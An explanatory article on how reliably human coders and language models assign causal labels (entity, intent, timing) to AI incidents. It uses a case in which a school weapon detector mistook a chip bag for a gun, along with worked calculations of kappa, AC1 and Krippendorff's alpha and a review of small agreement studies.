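# How reliably human coders classify the causes of AI incidents

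## What coders are asked to decide about an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Several public databases collect these events, mostly from news coverage, and label them so that researchers and officials can sort and count them. Some labels describe the harm, such as a death or a leak of private data. Causal labels record whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether anyone intended it, and whether the problem arose before or after the system went into use. A coder reads the reports and picks labels from a fixed list, guided by a codebook of written definitions, rules and examples. When an article or policy paper gives the share of AI incidents that were intentional, that figure is a count of coders' choices, so its reliability depends on how consistently they choose.

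### The databases and what a coder reads

The AI Incident Database, created and maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public. Its editors group the news coverage of each event into a single numbered entry (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Time). Entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gathers and classifies news stories automatically. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, accepts public submissions, as the AI Incident Database does.

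The three collect slightly different events. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database includes near misses and AIAAIC includes events that could have caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

Coders usually work from a handful of press articles. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those. The articles rarely contain system logs, contracts or test results. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) wrote that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident, whereas mandatory reports in aviation include analytical findings. Some codebooks restrict the evidence further. In a pilot study described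 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), reviewers had to rely on the raw reports alone and set aside anything they already knew about the case.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that researchers have attributed to AI. Sidhu and colleagues consider its causal labels perhaps the most prominent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives their current wording in a version dated March 2026. There are three labels, each with three levels, and coders assign every case exactly one level per label.

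| Label | Level | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "caused by a decision or action made by humans" |
| | AI | "caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" |
| | Other | "arises from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone"; also when the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| | Unintentional | "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
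| | Other | the description does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | "before the AI is deployed" |
| | Post-deployment | "after the AI model has been trained and deployed" |
| | Other | "across both pre- and post-deployment phases"; also when the description gives no clear time |

Three labels with three levels each allow 27 combinations. The "other" level is the only place for mixed cases, and it also has to hold unclear ones. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents taken from news stories, keeps the entity, intent and timing labels but drops "other" from all three. That leaves eight combinations and no way to record that a cause was shared.

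Slattery and colleagues built the taxonomy to classify risks as other documents describe them. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded 1,480 of them; another 136 lacked the information needed to judge entity, intent or timing. A typical item is a single phrase, such as a risk of compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information. Others later applied the scheme to events that had already happened. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether a taxonomy of possible risks can be adapted to records of actual incidents.

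The longer definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy page, which the database calls provisional, still reflect the taxonomy's origin in risk frameworks. The entity label records which entity is "presented as the main cause of the risk". This works for a sentence in a risk framework because its one author usually had a cause in mind. An incident entry may hold several articles by different journalists, each covering a different part of the story, and none of the journalists may have tried to identify a main cause.

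The same page gives examples, which clarify some cases but make others harder to classify. Choosing poor training data and improper use count as human causes, while an AI system generating harmful content counts as an AI cause. A chatbot that produces slurs because its developers chose bad data fits both descriptions. Coding errors that leave a model vulnerable are classified as occurring before deployment, and misuse as occurring after it. Deployment begins when end users, not just developers, are using the product.

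Slattery and colleagues coded the entity as "other" for 21% of their risks. The AI Incident Database, which also uses the scheme, did so for under 1% of its labelled incidents (8, compared with 699 labelled AI and 281 labelled human). Some drop is expected because real events are more specific than abstract risks, but it seems unlikely that mixed causes almost vanish in real incidents. The March 2026 wording of "other" mentions human-AI interaction, but the database's definition does not. That difference alone could lead coders to label shared causes as either AI or human.

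### What the other taxonomies ask

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced two earlier schemes for the same database. In the first, documented on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders estimate the "probable level of intent" as accident, deliberate or expected, or unclear. Of 100 incidents, they marked 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. A separate field records the type of failure inside the AI system. "Specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted, "robustness" means that its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" means that nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it ran. The counts for this field add up to more than 100, so an incident could have more than one cause.

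CSET's second version is mainly a taxonomy of harm. Its causal question is whether the harm "can be directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. An event that fails this test stays in the database but does not count as AI harm under CSET's definition. Coders also record how much human oversight the system had while operating, on a three-level scale from none to a person who actively chooses to follow the system's suggestion. Two people classify every incident independently before a peer review. The process is slow, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports 214 incidents with these labels.

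The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy of Pittaras and McGregor is the most technical of the group. The coder first records what the system was for, then how it worked, and then which technical fault caused the failure, for example a bias in the distribution of its training data. Press reports seldom identify the fault, so coders may draw on similar past incidents and expert knowledge, and they mark each label "known" or "potential". Slightly more than half of the labels in the first 41 incidents were "potential". Incidents had an average of 3.78 technical failure causes, whereas the MIT scheme would allow one entity per incident.

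A coder who writes "robustness" under the first CSET scheme and a coder who writes "human" under the MIT scheme do not necessarily disagree. Sidhu and colleagues see some value in having several schemes, because the schemes serve different purposes. The harder problem arises when two coders apply the same scheme to the same reports and still choose different labels.

### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

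On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system mistook his bag of chips for a gun. The county's schools installed the system, made by Omnilert, in 2023. It searches images from 7,000 school cameras for weapons and sends alerts to school staff.

The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reconstructed the steps between the alert and the arrival of the police. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, took the object for a gun and forwarded it to the school system. The district's security department then reviewed the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The school's principal did not know of the cancellation, according to the district's spokesperson, and contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the county police.

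A November 2026 lawsuit alleges that officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, and that the principal forwarded a screenshot of it more than ten minutes later without checking whether the alert was still active. It also alleges that police handcuffed four teenagers, not one. These allegations come from the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page, which summarises the complaint on behalf of the plaintiffs.

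The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* entry assigns the labels AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The "AI" label is easy to justify because the detector misread an ordinary object, and without that error nothing else would have happened. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded the same event under their own scheme for incidents involving children. They also named a robustness and reliability failure as the primary cause, and they listed the absence of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing cause. The Banner's account differs slightly, suggesting that people checked the image twice but that the second, correct check did not reach everyone who needed it.

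That detail supports the label "human". Security staff had already caught the machine's mistake by the time the police set out, and the officers went to the school because a person passed on an alert that was no longer valid. Spokespersons for both the company and the school district told The Banner that the technology had worked as intended. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is not absurd, since the tool is meant to flag possible weapons for people to assess. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed the same product in the same year and sends its alerts only to its security team, who review them before involving the police. Its head of school safety reported no false positives, so its procedure has not yet been tested by an error like Baltimore County's. Still, the comparison shows that people decide who receives an alert.

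A third coder could reasonably choose "other". Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the case with one in which people had trusted an AI-written summary of hunting rules, and placed the failure at the handover, where something that still needed interpretation "was treated as reliable enough to act on". That is close to a definition of human-AI interaction, which the March 2026 wording puts under "other".

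Coders could disagree about timing in a similar way. The harm clearly came after deployment, two years after the cameras went live, but the label can also refer to when the cause arose. If the detector confused a crumpled bag with a pistol because of a flaw in its training, that flaw predates its use in any school, and the database's own example of a coding error supports "pre-deployment". The lawsuit could support the same label. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols" to guard against false alerts, an omission that would date from before the system was switched on. A coder could reply that deployment had already begun by then, because end users somewhere already had Omnilert's product. A coder who thinks a training flaw and a botched cancellation both mattered has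 good reason to choose "other", since the cause would span both phases.

Intent looks like the easy label here, since nobody wanted the student in handcuffs, although even that depends on whose expectations count.

The choice also depends on which articles the coder reads. The AI Incident Database entry is based on three reports, from CBS, the Guardian and ABC7. The Guardian reported in its opening sentence that the AI system called the local police, but The Banner reported that people made every call after the company forwarded the alert. A coder who read only the Guardian's version would have little reason to consider any label but "AI".

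### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or one coder on two occasions, give the same case the same label. Validity is the degree to which the label is true of the case. In the Kenwood case, two coders who read only the Guardian's opening might agree on "AI" because both wrongly believe that the machine summoned the police. Two others who read everything, including the complaint, might disagree, with one choosing "AI" and the other "human", even though both have the facts right.

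If each case has one correct label, two coders who disagree cannot both be right. Disagreement on 30% of cases therefore means that at least 15% of their labels are wrong. But two coders can also agree on every case and be wrong on any number of them, so studies of agreement can show that labels are too inconsistent to be accurate but cannot by themselves show that labels are accurate.

It is also unclear whether a causal label for an AI incident should describe the press coverage or the incident itself. Under the definition on the database's page, a coder should choose "AI" if all the articles blame the AI system, and the label is valid if it reflects the articles. The March 2026 wording refers to what caused the risk and doesn't mention how anyone presents it. Under that wording, a label could reflect the articles accurately and still be wrong about the incident. People who use the published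 figures mostly want to know what caused the incidents, but coders who have only the press coverage can mostly just record the causes reported there.

### Who uses the labels, and who now assigns them

The MIT labels are published mainly through the AI Incident Tracker, a set of interactive charts built on the AI Incident Database. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, lists 1,600 classified incidents and presents the tracker as a remedy for databases whose inconsistent structure limits their use in policymaking. The *World Disasters Report 2026* and Time have both used its output. The initiative also uses the causal labels to make claims about trends. Its *AI Incident Tracker* page states that the proportion of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021 and that the proportion attributed to humans has also risen. On the home page, the initiative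 advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

Most of these labels come from language models rather than human coders. The models have done the labelling since 2025, through a tool that Mylius (2025) introduced as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The tool sends all the raw reports on an incident to a model, which summarises them and assigns the causal and risk-type labels. The model rates the severity of the harm in response to a second request. It also writes a short justification for each decision so that people can trace errors. Mylius automated the work because the number of incidents could soon outgrow what people can read, and because a machine can relabel the whole collection whenever a taxonomy changes. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.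 Mylius reported no comparable figure for the causal labels.

Researchers who automate the coding of incidents still need human coders, because they need labels to compare the machine's with. In the pilot study of June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research label ten incidents independently. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. Each model was scored on how often it matched the consensus, and the pass mark was the level of agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion. Where models fell well short of it, the team rewrote the instructions and tried again. A model that passes this test matches the consensus about as well as the reviewers first matched each other, so the value of a pass depends on how closely the reviewers agreed.

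## How agreement between coders is measured

Percent agreement is the share of cases to which two coders gave the same label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used it, under the name "exact match percentage", as the main measure for the causal labels in its pilot study. It is easy to understand and involves no assumption about chance. But two coders who labelled at random would also agree some of the time, and very often if both favoured the same label. Statisticians have therefore devised coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Statisticians disagree about how to define chance agreement, and for some causal labels the same data can show nearly perfect or poor agreement depending on the definition used.

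### Cohen's kappa and a worked example

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known coefficient, kappa, in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's model of chance assumes that each coder picks categories at random, but at the same overall rates as in their actual coding. If a coder chose "human" for 30% of incidents, the assumed probability of that coder choosing "human" is 30% for any incident, regardless of the articles' content. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

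Incident databases mostly record harm from systems already in use, so pre-deployment labels are likely to be rare. Suppose two coders label the timing of 100 incidents. Each marks 3 as pre-deployment and 97 as post-deployment, but they have only one pre-deployment incident in common.

| | Coder B: pre-deployment | Coder B: post-deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: pre-deployment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
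| Coder A: post-deployment | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

They agree on 1 + 95 = 96 incidents, so Pₒ is 0.96. By chance, both would mark a given incident as pre-deployment with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and both would mark it as post-deployment with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Pₑ is the sum, 0.9418. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.0182 / 0.0582, or 0.31.

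Now suppose that the same coders also label intent, that each labels 50 of the 100 incidents intentional and 50 unintentional, and that they again agree on 96. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92. Kappa is higher for intent than for timing, even with the same four disagreements, because it depends on the gap between chance and perfect agreement. That gap is 50 percentage points for intent but fewer than 6 for timing, where the four disagreements account for most of it.

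This is why raw agreement on timing is a poor measure of reliability. Someone who marked all 100 incidents as post-deployment without reading any articles would agree with coder A on 97 of them, with a kappa of exactly 0. Coder B, who read every article, agreed with coder A on 96.

### Why a rare label makes kappa hard to read

Kappa reveals careless coding, but when a label is rare, a few cases can change its value greatly. In every row of the table, each coder applies the pre-deployment label to three incidents, and only the number of incidents they agree on varies. The last column gives AC1, an alternative coefficient explained below.

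| Incidents both coders marked pre-deployment | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each additional match raises kappa by about a third of the distance from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1). In every row, both coders would report that 3% of incidents arose before deployment, even where they never picked the same incident.

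Real coding data show the same pattern. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled how organisations responded to AI incidents. Both assigned the label for conflict-of-interest protections to the same 1 of 300 records, but one coder alone assigned it to 2 more and the other alone to 7 more. Agreement was 97% and kappa was 0.17. Both assigned the label for environmental impact to only the same 10 records, so its kappa was 1.00. When a label is rare, kappa can therefore be high or low depending on how the coders label a few records.

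If all coders use the same label for every case, expected agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened on five items in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study in which eight raters assessed extracts from medical records. On another item, the raters reached 97% agreement, but kappa was 0.027.

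### Gwet's AC1

Many statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid it. The formula has the same shape as kappa's, with a different estimate of chance:

Pₑ = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

K is the number of labels and πₖ is the average share of cases to which the coders gave label k. Gwet assumed that coders match by luck only on cases where they are guessing, and he estimated the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread. In the timing example, Pₑ is 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582. This assumes that the coders guessed on about 12 of the 100 incidents and matched by luck on half of those. AC1 is (0.96 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582), or about 0.96. On the evenly split intent label, AC1 is 0.92, the same as kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing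 rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that AC1 and kappa are equal when a label applies to half the cases, and that AC1 otherwise stays closer to percent agreement.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for general use. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. All three agreed on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues found that this paradox of high agreement and low kappa becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of cases. They argue that a coefficient near zero misdescribes evaluators who almost always agree.

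That complaint about kappa is fair, but AC1 has the opposite fault. It is 0.97 for coder A and the person who read nothing, and 0.94 for two coders who never agree on a pre-deployment incident. AC1's assumption about guessing is also doubtful for AI incidents. A coder who cannot tell when a fault arose may choose "post-deployment" out of habit, and the more often coders do this, the more lopsided the labels become and the less guessing AC1 assumes. Zec and colleagues describe a similar problem in their data. Their evaluators agreed on trial design partly because they all lacked the expertise to tell unusual designs from the common one. AC1 for that item was still 0.78, while kappa was 0.23.

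Neither coefficient can replace the table of counts, which shows the most useful fact about the timing example. Five incidents received a pre-deployment label from at least one coder, and only one of the five received it from both.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. To find Dₑ, the researcher pools all the coders' labels and calculates how often two labels drawn at random would differ. In the timing example, the pool holds 200 labels, 6 of them pre-deployment, so two labels drawn at random would differ 5.85% of the time. The coders disagreed on 4% of incidents, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0585, or 0.32. A rare label therefore affects alpha much as it affects kappa.

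Unlike kappa, alpha makes no allowance for differences in how often each coder uses a label. Suppose one coder attributes 20 of 100 incidents to humans and another attributes 60, including all of the first coder's 20. They agree on 60 incidents. Kappa is 0.29 because Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies, which allows for one coder choosing "human" three times as often as the other. Alpha is 0.17 because it pools both coders' labels, so that difference counts as disagreement like any other. Alpha suits causal labels better here because the published human share would be 20% or 60% depending on which coder was used.

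With two coders, alpha is close to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that averages the coders' label rates before calculating chance agreement. Based on the formulas in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, pi and Cohen's kappa give the same result only when each label's rate is the same for both coders. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to kappa when two coders label every case, but the example shows that this is not quite right.

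Researchers often choose alpha because it works with any number of coders and allows for cases that some of them skipped. Fleiss' kappa also handles several coders and pools their labels, but it requires the same number of labels for every case. In incident coding, researchers who use alpha have to decide what counts as a missing answer. If a coder chose "other" because the report left the cause unclear, they could treat that as a label or as a missing answer, and alpha may differ considerably depending on the choice.

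### Ordered labels and multiple labels

For a severity scale from 1 to 4, a coder who chose 2 when a colleague chose 3 was closer than one who chose 4 when a colleague chose 1. Weighted kappa takes this into account. It gives each disagreement a cost, adds up the costs, and compares the total with the total expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed cost) / (expected cost)

The penalty for a disagreement is proportional to the distance between the labels with linear weights, and to the square of that distance with quadratic weights. Under quadratic weights, a gap of three steps therefore counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa defines chance agreement the same way as ordinary kappa. Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

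Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, chose coefficients to suit their labels when they compared patients' complaints with staff reports at a London hospital. They used AC1 for the kind of problem, which has no order, and weighted kappa for the level of harm, which is ordered. Weighted kappa does not suit the entity label, because its categories (human, AI and other) have no order. The timing label seems only partly ordered. Its "other" category could go in the middle for causes that span both phases, but it also includes cases with no clear time, which don't fit on a scale.

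Ordered scales have a problem similar to the rare-label problem when nearly all the scores are close together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their average scores fell within one point of each other 92% of the time, yet alpha was −0.04. Across all the qualities they rated, AC2 ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, while alpha was at most 0.42.

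Some incident taxonomies allow several causes per case. Popchanovska and colleagues handled multiple labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders assigned by the number at least one of them assigned. If one coder lists robustness and assurance and the other lists only robustness, the index is 0.5. The index does not correct for agreement expected by chance.

### What counts as good agreement

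In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed verbal labels for ranges of kappa, though they acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Mary McHugh later proposed stricter wording. Researchers still widely use Landis and Koch's labels, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative applied them to agreement between its own reviewers.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh (cut-offs up to 0.01 lower) |
|---|---|---|
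| 0 or below | Poor | None |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Strong, or almost perfect above 0.90 |

*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports McHugh's objection that "substantial" is a misleading word for 61% agreement in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. The objection relies on reading kappa as percent agreement, but when coders use two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.61 means they agree on about 80% of cases. Still, McHugh is right that readers cannot tell from an adjective whether the remaining disagreement matters.

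Social scientists who follow Krippendorff's thresholds rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from 0.667 to 0.80, and discard anything lower. A coefficient of 0.65 would be too low to use under this rule, but "substantial" to Landis and Koch and "moderate" to McHugh. Krippendorff's thresholds are also conventions. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a guide to software for calculating alpha, follows Krippendorff in suggesting that the right threshold may depend on context. A mistaken conclusion that could change a law calls for a higher minimum than one that would only prompt further reading.

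A fixed threshold also doesn't account for features of the task that affect kappa regardless of the coders' skill. If two coders each label 85% of cases correctly, make their errors independently and at random, and work with equally common labels, their kappa is 0.60 with three labels and 0.49 with two. Under these conditions, dropping "other" from the entity label, as *RiskNet* did, would lower kappa even if the coders were just as accurate. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which is why Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. They also consider the Landis and Koch bands unsuitable for AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which examined diagnoses of personality disorder, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate" on those bands) and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") on the same data.

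*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a research manual, suggests that a lower kappa, around 0.4, may be more acceptable for large collections because individual errors can even out in the total. This happens when errors fall equally in both directions. If coders share a habit of choosing "AI" in doubtful cases, adding more incidents repeats the error instead of cancelling it out.

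### How much a small study can show

Every agreement figure is an estimate from a sample of cases. If two coders match on 7 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate across all incidents runs from about 40% to 89%, using the Wilson method for proportions. With 70 matches in 100 incidents, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative noted that relabelling one incident in its ten-incident pilot moves the score by ten percentage points, and it treated differences of one or two incidents as noise.

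The reviewers assigned three causal labels to each of the ten incidents, which gives 30 comparisons. The three comparisons for each incident are not independent, because a coder who misunderstands the incident is likely to get more than one label wrong. The 30 comparisons therefore provide less information than comparisons from 30 separate incidents would.

Kappa is more uncertain than percentage agreement when a label is rare. In the timing example, 96% agreement has an interval of about 90% to 98%, whereas the usual large-sample formula for kappa gives about −0.2 to 0.8. The kappa interval is only a rough guide, because the formula works poorly with so few pre-deployment cases. Zec and colleagues report a kappa interval from −1 to 1 for their item on randomisation, which covers every value kappa can take. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* does not calculate kappa for its 36 judgments,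 because its researchers expected the uneven use of labels to make the result misleading. James recommends reporting confidence intervals with every agreement score.

### Checking labels against better evidence

Agreement coefficients compare coders with each other. Measuring how often coders are right requires a reference based on better information than they had, such as an official investigation or trial evidence. Suppose investigators establish that 10 of 100 incidents were intentional. A coder who has read only the press coverage labels 8 of those 10 as intentional, and 9 of the other 90. The coder is then right about 89 of the 100 incidents.

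Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other cases that the coder keeps out of the category, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of the coder's "intentional" labels that are correct, here 8 of 17, or 47%.

Predictive value depends on how common the category is. If 50 of the 100 incidents had been intentional, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced 40 correct "intentional" labels and 5 wrong ones, for a predictive value of 89%. A coder who performs well on a balanced set of test cases may therefore produce mostly false labels for a rare category in the full database.

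Agreement is weak evidence about any of these quantities because it depends on whether coders make the same mistakes. If two coders choose between two labels and each is right on 85% of cases, they will agree on about 75% of cases if their errors are independent, 70% if they never err on the same case, and 100% if they always do. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. Shared sources can have the same effect. For example, two coders who read only the Guardian's account of the Kenwood case could make the same error, and a consensus discussion between them would not reveal it.

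## What agreement studies of AI incidents have found

Several research teams have had two or more people label the same AI incidents independently and measured how often the labels matched. Their results range from a weighted kappa of 0.31 to a perfect kappa of 1.00. But few of these studies deal with causes, and most use schemes other than the MIT taxonomy. The most direct test of the MIT causal labels is the pilot study the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026.

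### The MIT pilot

The team chose the pilot's ten incidents by risk domain rather than at random. It took one from each of the seven domains in the MIT taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common: discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and failures of AI systems. Rare kinds of incident therefore make up a larger share of the sample than of the database.

The two reviewers disagreed a good deal, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. The initiative suggested several reasons, including differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports, and taxonomies that require judgment about matters such as causality. On the causal labels, all eight language models in the study matched the reviewers' consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other. The initiative concluded that the causal taxonomy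 was the easiest of the five for the models.

That conclusion depends on how high the human baseline was. The initiative attributes the models' poor results on the EU AI Act labels partly to the relatively high agreement between the reviewers. By the same reasoning, the models may have beaten the baseline on causes easily because the reviewers agreed so little. One of the models, Haiku 4.5, comfortably beat that baseline even though its self-consistency averaged only 69% across the five taxonomies when the team ran it three times on the same incidents.

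The test also favours the models, because the team scored them against the consensus but scored the reviewers against each other's first attempts. A consensus should contain fewer mistakes than a first attempt, since discussion removes some. In the earlier example, two reviewers are each right on 85% of two-way choices and err independently, so they agree on about 75%. If discussion always settles a disagreement correctly, the consensus is wrong only where both made the same mistake, which is about 2% of the time. An equally accurate third person would match this consensus on 83% of ratings and would appear nine percentage points better than the reviewers. A model that was right on only 76% of ratings would still reach the 75% baseline. The advantage disappears only if discussion settles disagreements no better than chance.

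Pooling the three causal labels into one percentage hides which labels the reviewers disagreed on. Both reviewers may have chosen "post-deployment" almost every time, which would make agreement on timing high. If they agreed on timing in all ten incidents but on entity and intent in only six each, the pooled figure would be 22 of 30, or 73%, while agreement on entity and intent would be only 60%. The tracker's claims about rising shares of intentional and human-caused incidents depend on those two labels.

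The sample is also too small to estimate agreement precisely. Even if all 30 causal ratings were independent, 70% agreement would have a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 83%.

The pilot study measured only how closely models matched the classifications two people had agreed on for ten incidents. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative says on the tracker's website that the classifier's agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and the pilot report makes the stronger claim that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline. Slattery and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that nobody had formally tested how reliably independent users apply their taxonomy, and a study with two reviewers and ten incidents does not fill that gap. The initiative plans a larger study. It also intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for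 later checks, because it refined its EU AI Act instructions on the same ten incidents it used for testing.

### What went wrong in incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues tested a causal label on a much larger sample. Their coders assigned a single "failure mode" to each of 1,331 incidents involving children, choosing from at least eleven modes, such as malicious use, privacy leakage and hallucination. When a report described several technical, organisational or human failures, they had to choose the one most directly involved in the harm.

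Two members of the research team coded the incidents independently, and the team calculated agreement on a random sample of 150 before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. The coders also flagged cases in which they had to assume a plausible worst case because the report did not confirm that harm had fully occurred. Cohen's kappa for that flag was 0.58.

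An alpha of 0.67 means that the two coders agreed on about 73% of the 150 incidents and chose different failure modes for roughly 40, if those incidents had the same mix of failure modes as the whole collection. Jiao and colleagues treat all findings that depend on failure modes as provisional.

Coders agreed least on two distinctions. One was between violating contextual norms, such as by releasing a chatbot with adult themes to young teenagers, and failing to comply with regulations or governance rules. The other was between improper and malicious use. These distinctions affect the three most common failure modes: contextual norm violations (398 incidents), malicious use (228) and governance noncompliance (227). The ranking of individual failure modes is therefore less reliable than one might expect from the size of the dataset.

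The broader groupings may be more reliable. Jiao and colleagues sort the failure modes into four families, and each of the two difficult boundaries lies inside a single family. A coder who confuses norm violations with governance noncompliance still places the incident in the same family, human, organisational and contextual failures, which accounts for 779 of the 1,331 incidents. Likewise, improper and malicious use both count as misuse. However, the study gives no agreement figure for the families, and some confusion probably crosses between them. For example, among the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, coders attributed 138 to contextual norm violations, 100 to malicious use and 78 to governance noncompliance. Those incidents may well have different causes, but two coders could also easily sort the same deepfake case differently.

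### Labels for responses and security details

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to incidents, such as withdrawing a product or paying compensation, rather than causes. Responses are probably easier to code than causes because news articles tend to state them outright. The study is still useful because it is fairly large and compares a language model with each human coder separately.

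The two coders each labelled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 labels per record without seeing each other's choices or the model's. They worked from lists of actions that a model had extracted from news articles. This removed a common source of disagreement, because neither coder had to decide which parts of an article mattered.

Even so, the two coders chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of the 300 records (27%). The mean Jaccard index was 0.68. The team calculated a pooled kappa of 0.76 by treating every label on every record as a separate yes-or-no decision, 9,600 in all. The coders agreed on about 95% of these decisions, mostly that a label did not apply, even though they chose different sets of labels for nearly three quarters of the records.

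Some of the disagreement came from how readily the coders added labels. The published overlaps imply that one coder assigned 1,265 labels in total and the other 1,083. The first was apparently more willing to add another label when a response touched on several categories.

The model, GPT-5-mini, assigned 1,100 labels. Its pooled kappa was 0.84 with one coder and 0.88 with the other, so it agreed with each person better than they agreed with each other. This test is fairer than the one in the MIT pilot because it compares one coder's first attempt with another's. The model may have made fewer random mistakes than either person. But GPT-5-mini had also written the lists of actions, and its wording may have made them easier for it to classify. The test also does not show whether the lists were complete.

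A smaller study found a similar level of agreement between people. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) designed a form for reporting AI security incidents, in which a breach of an AI system's security leads to harm. Two team members tried the form on 16 incidents and revised its questions. Three team members then used the revised form to describe five incidents. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident, with a mean of 0.71.

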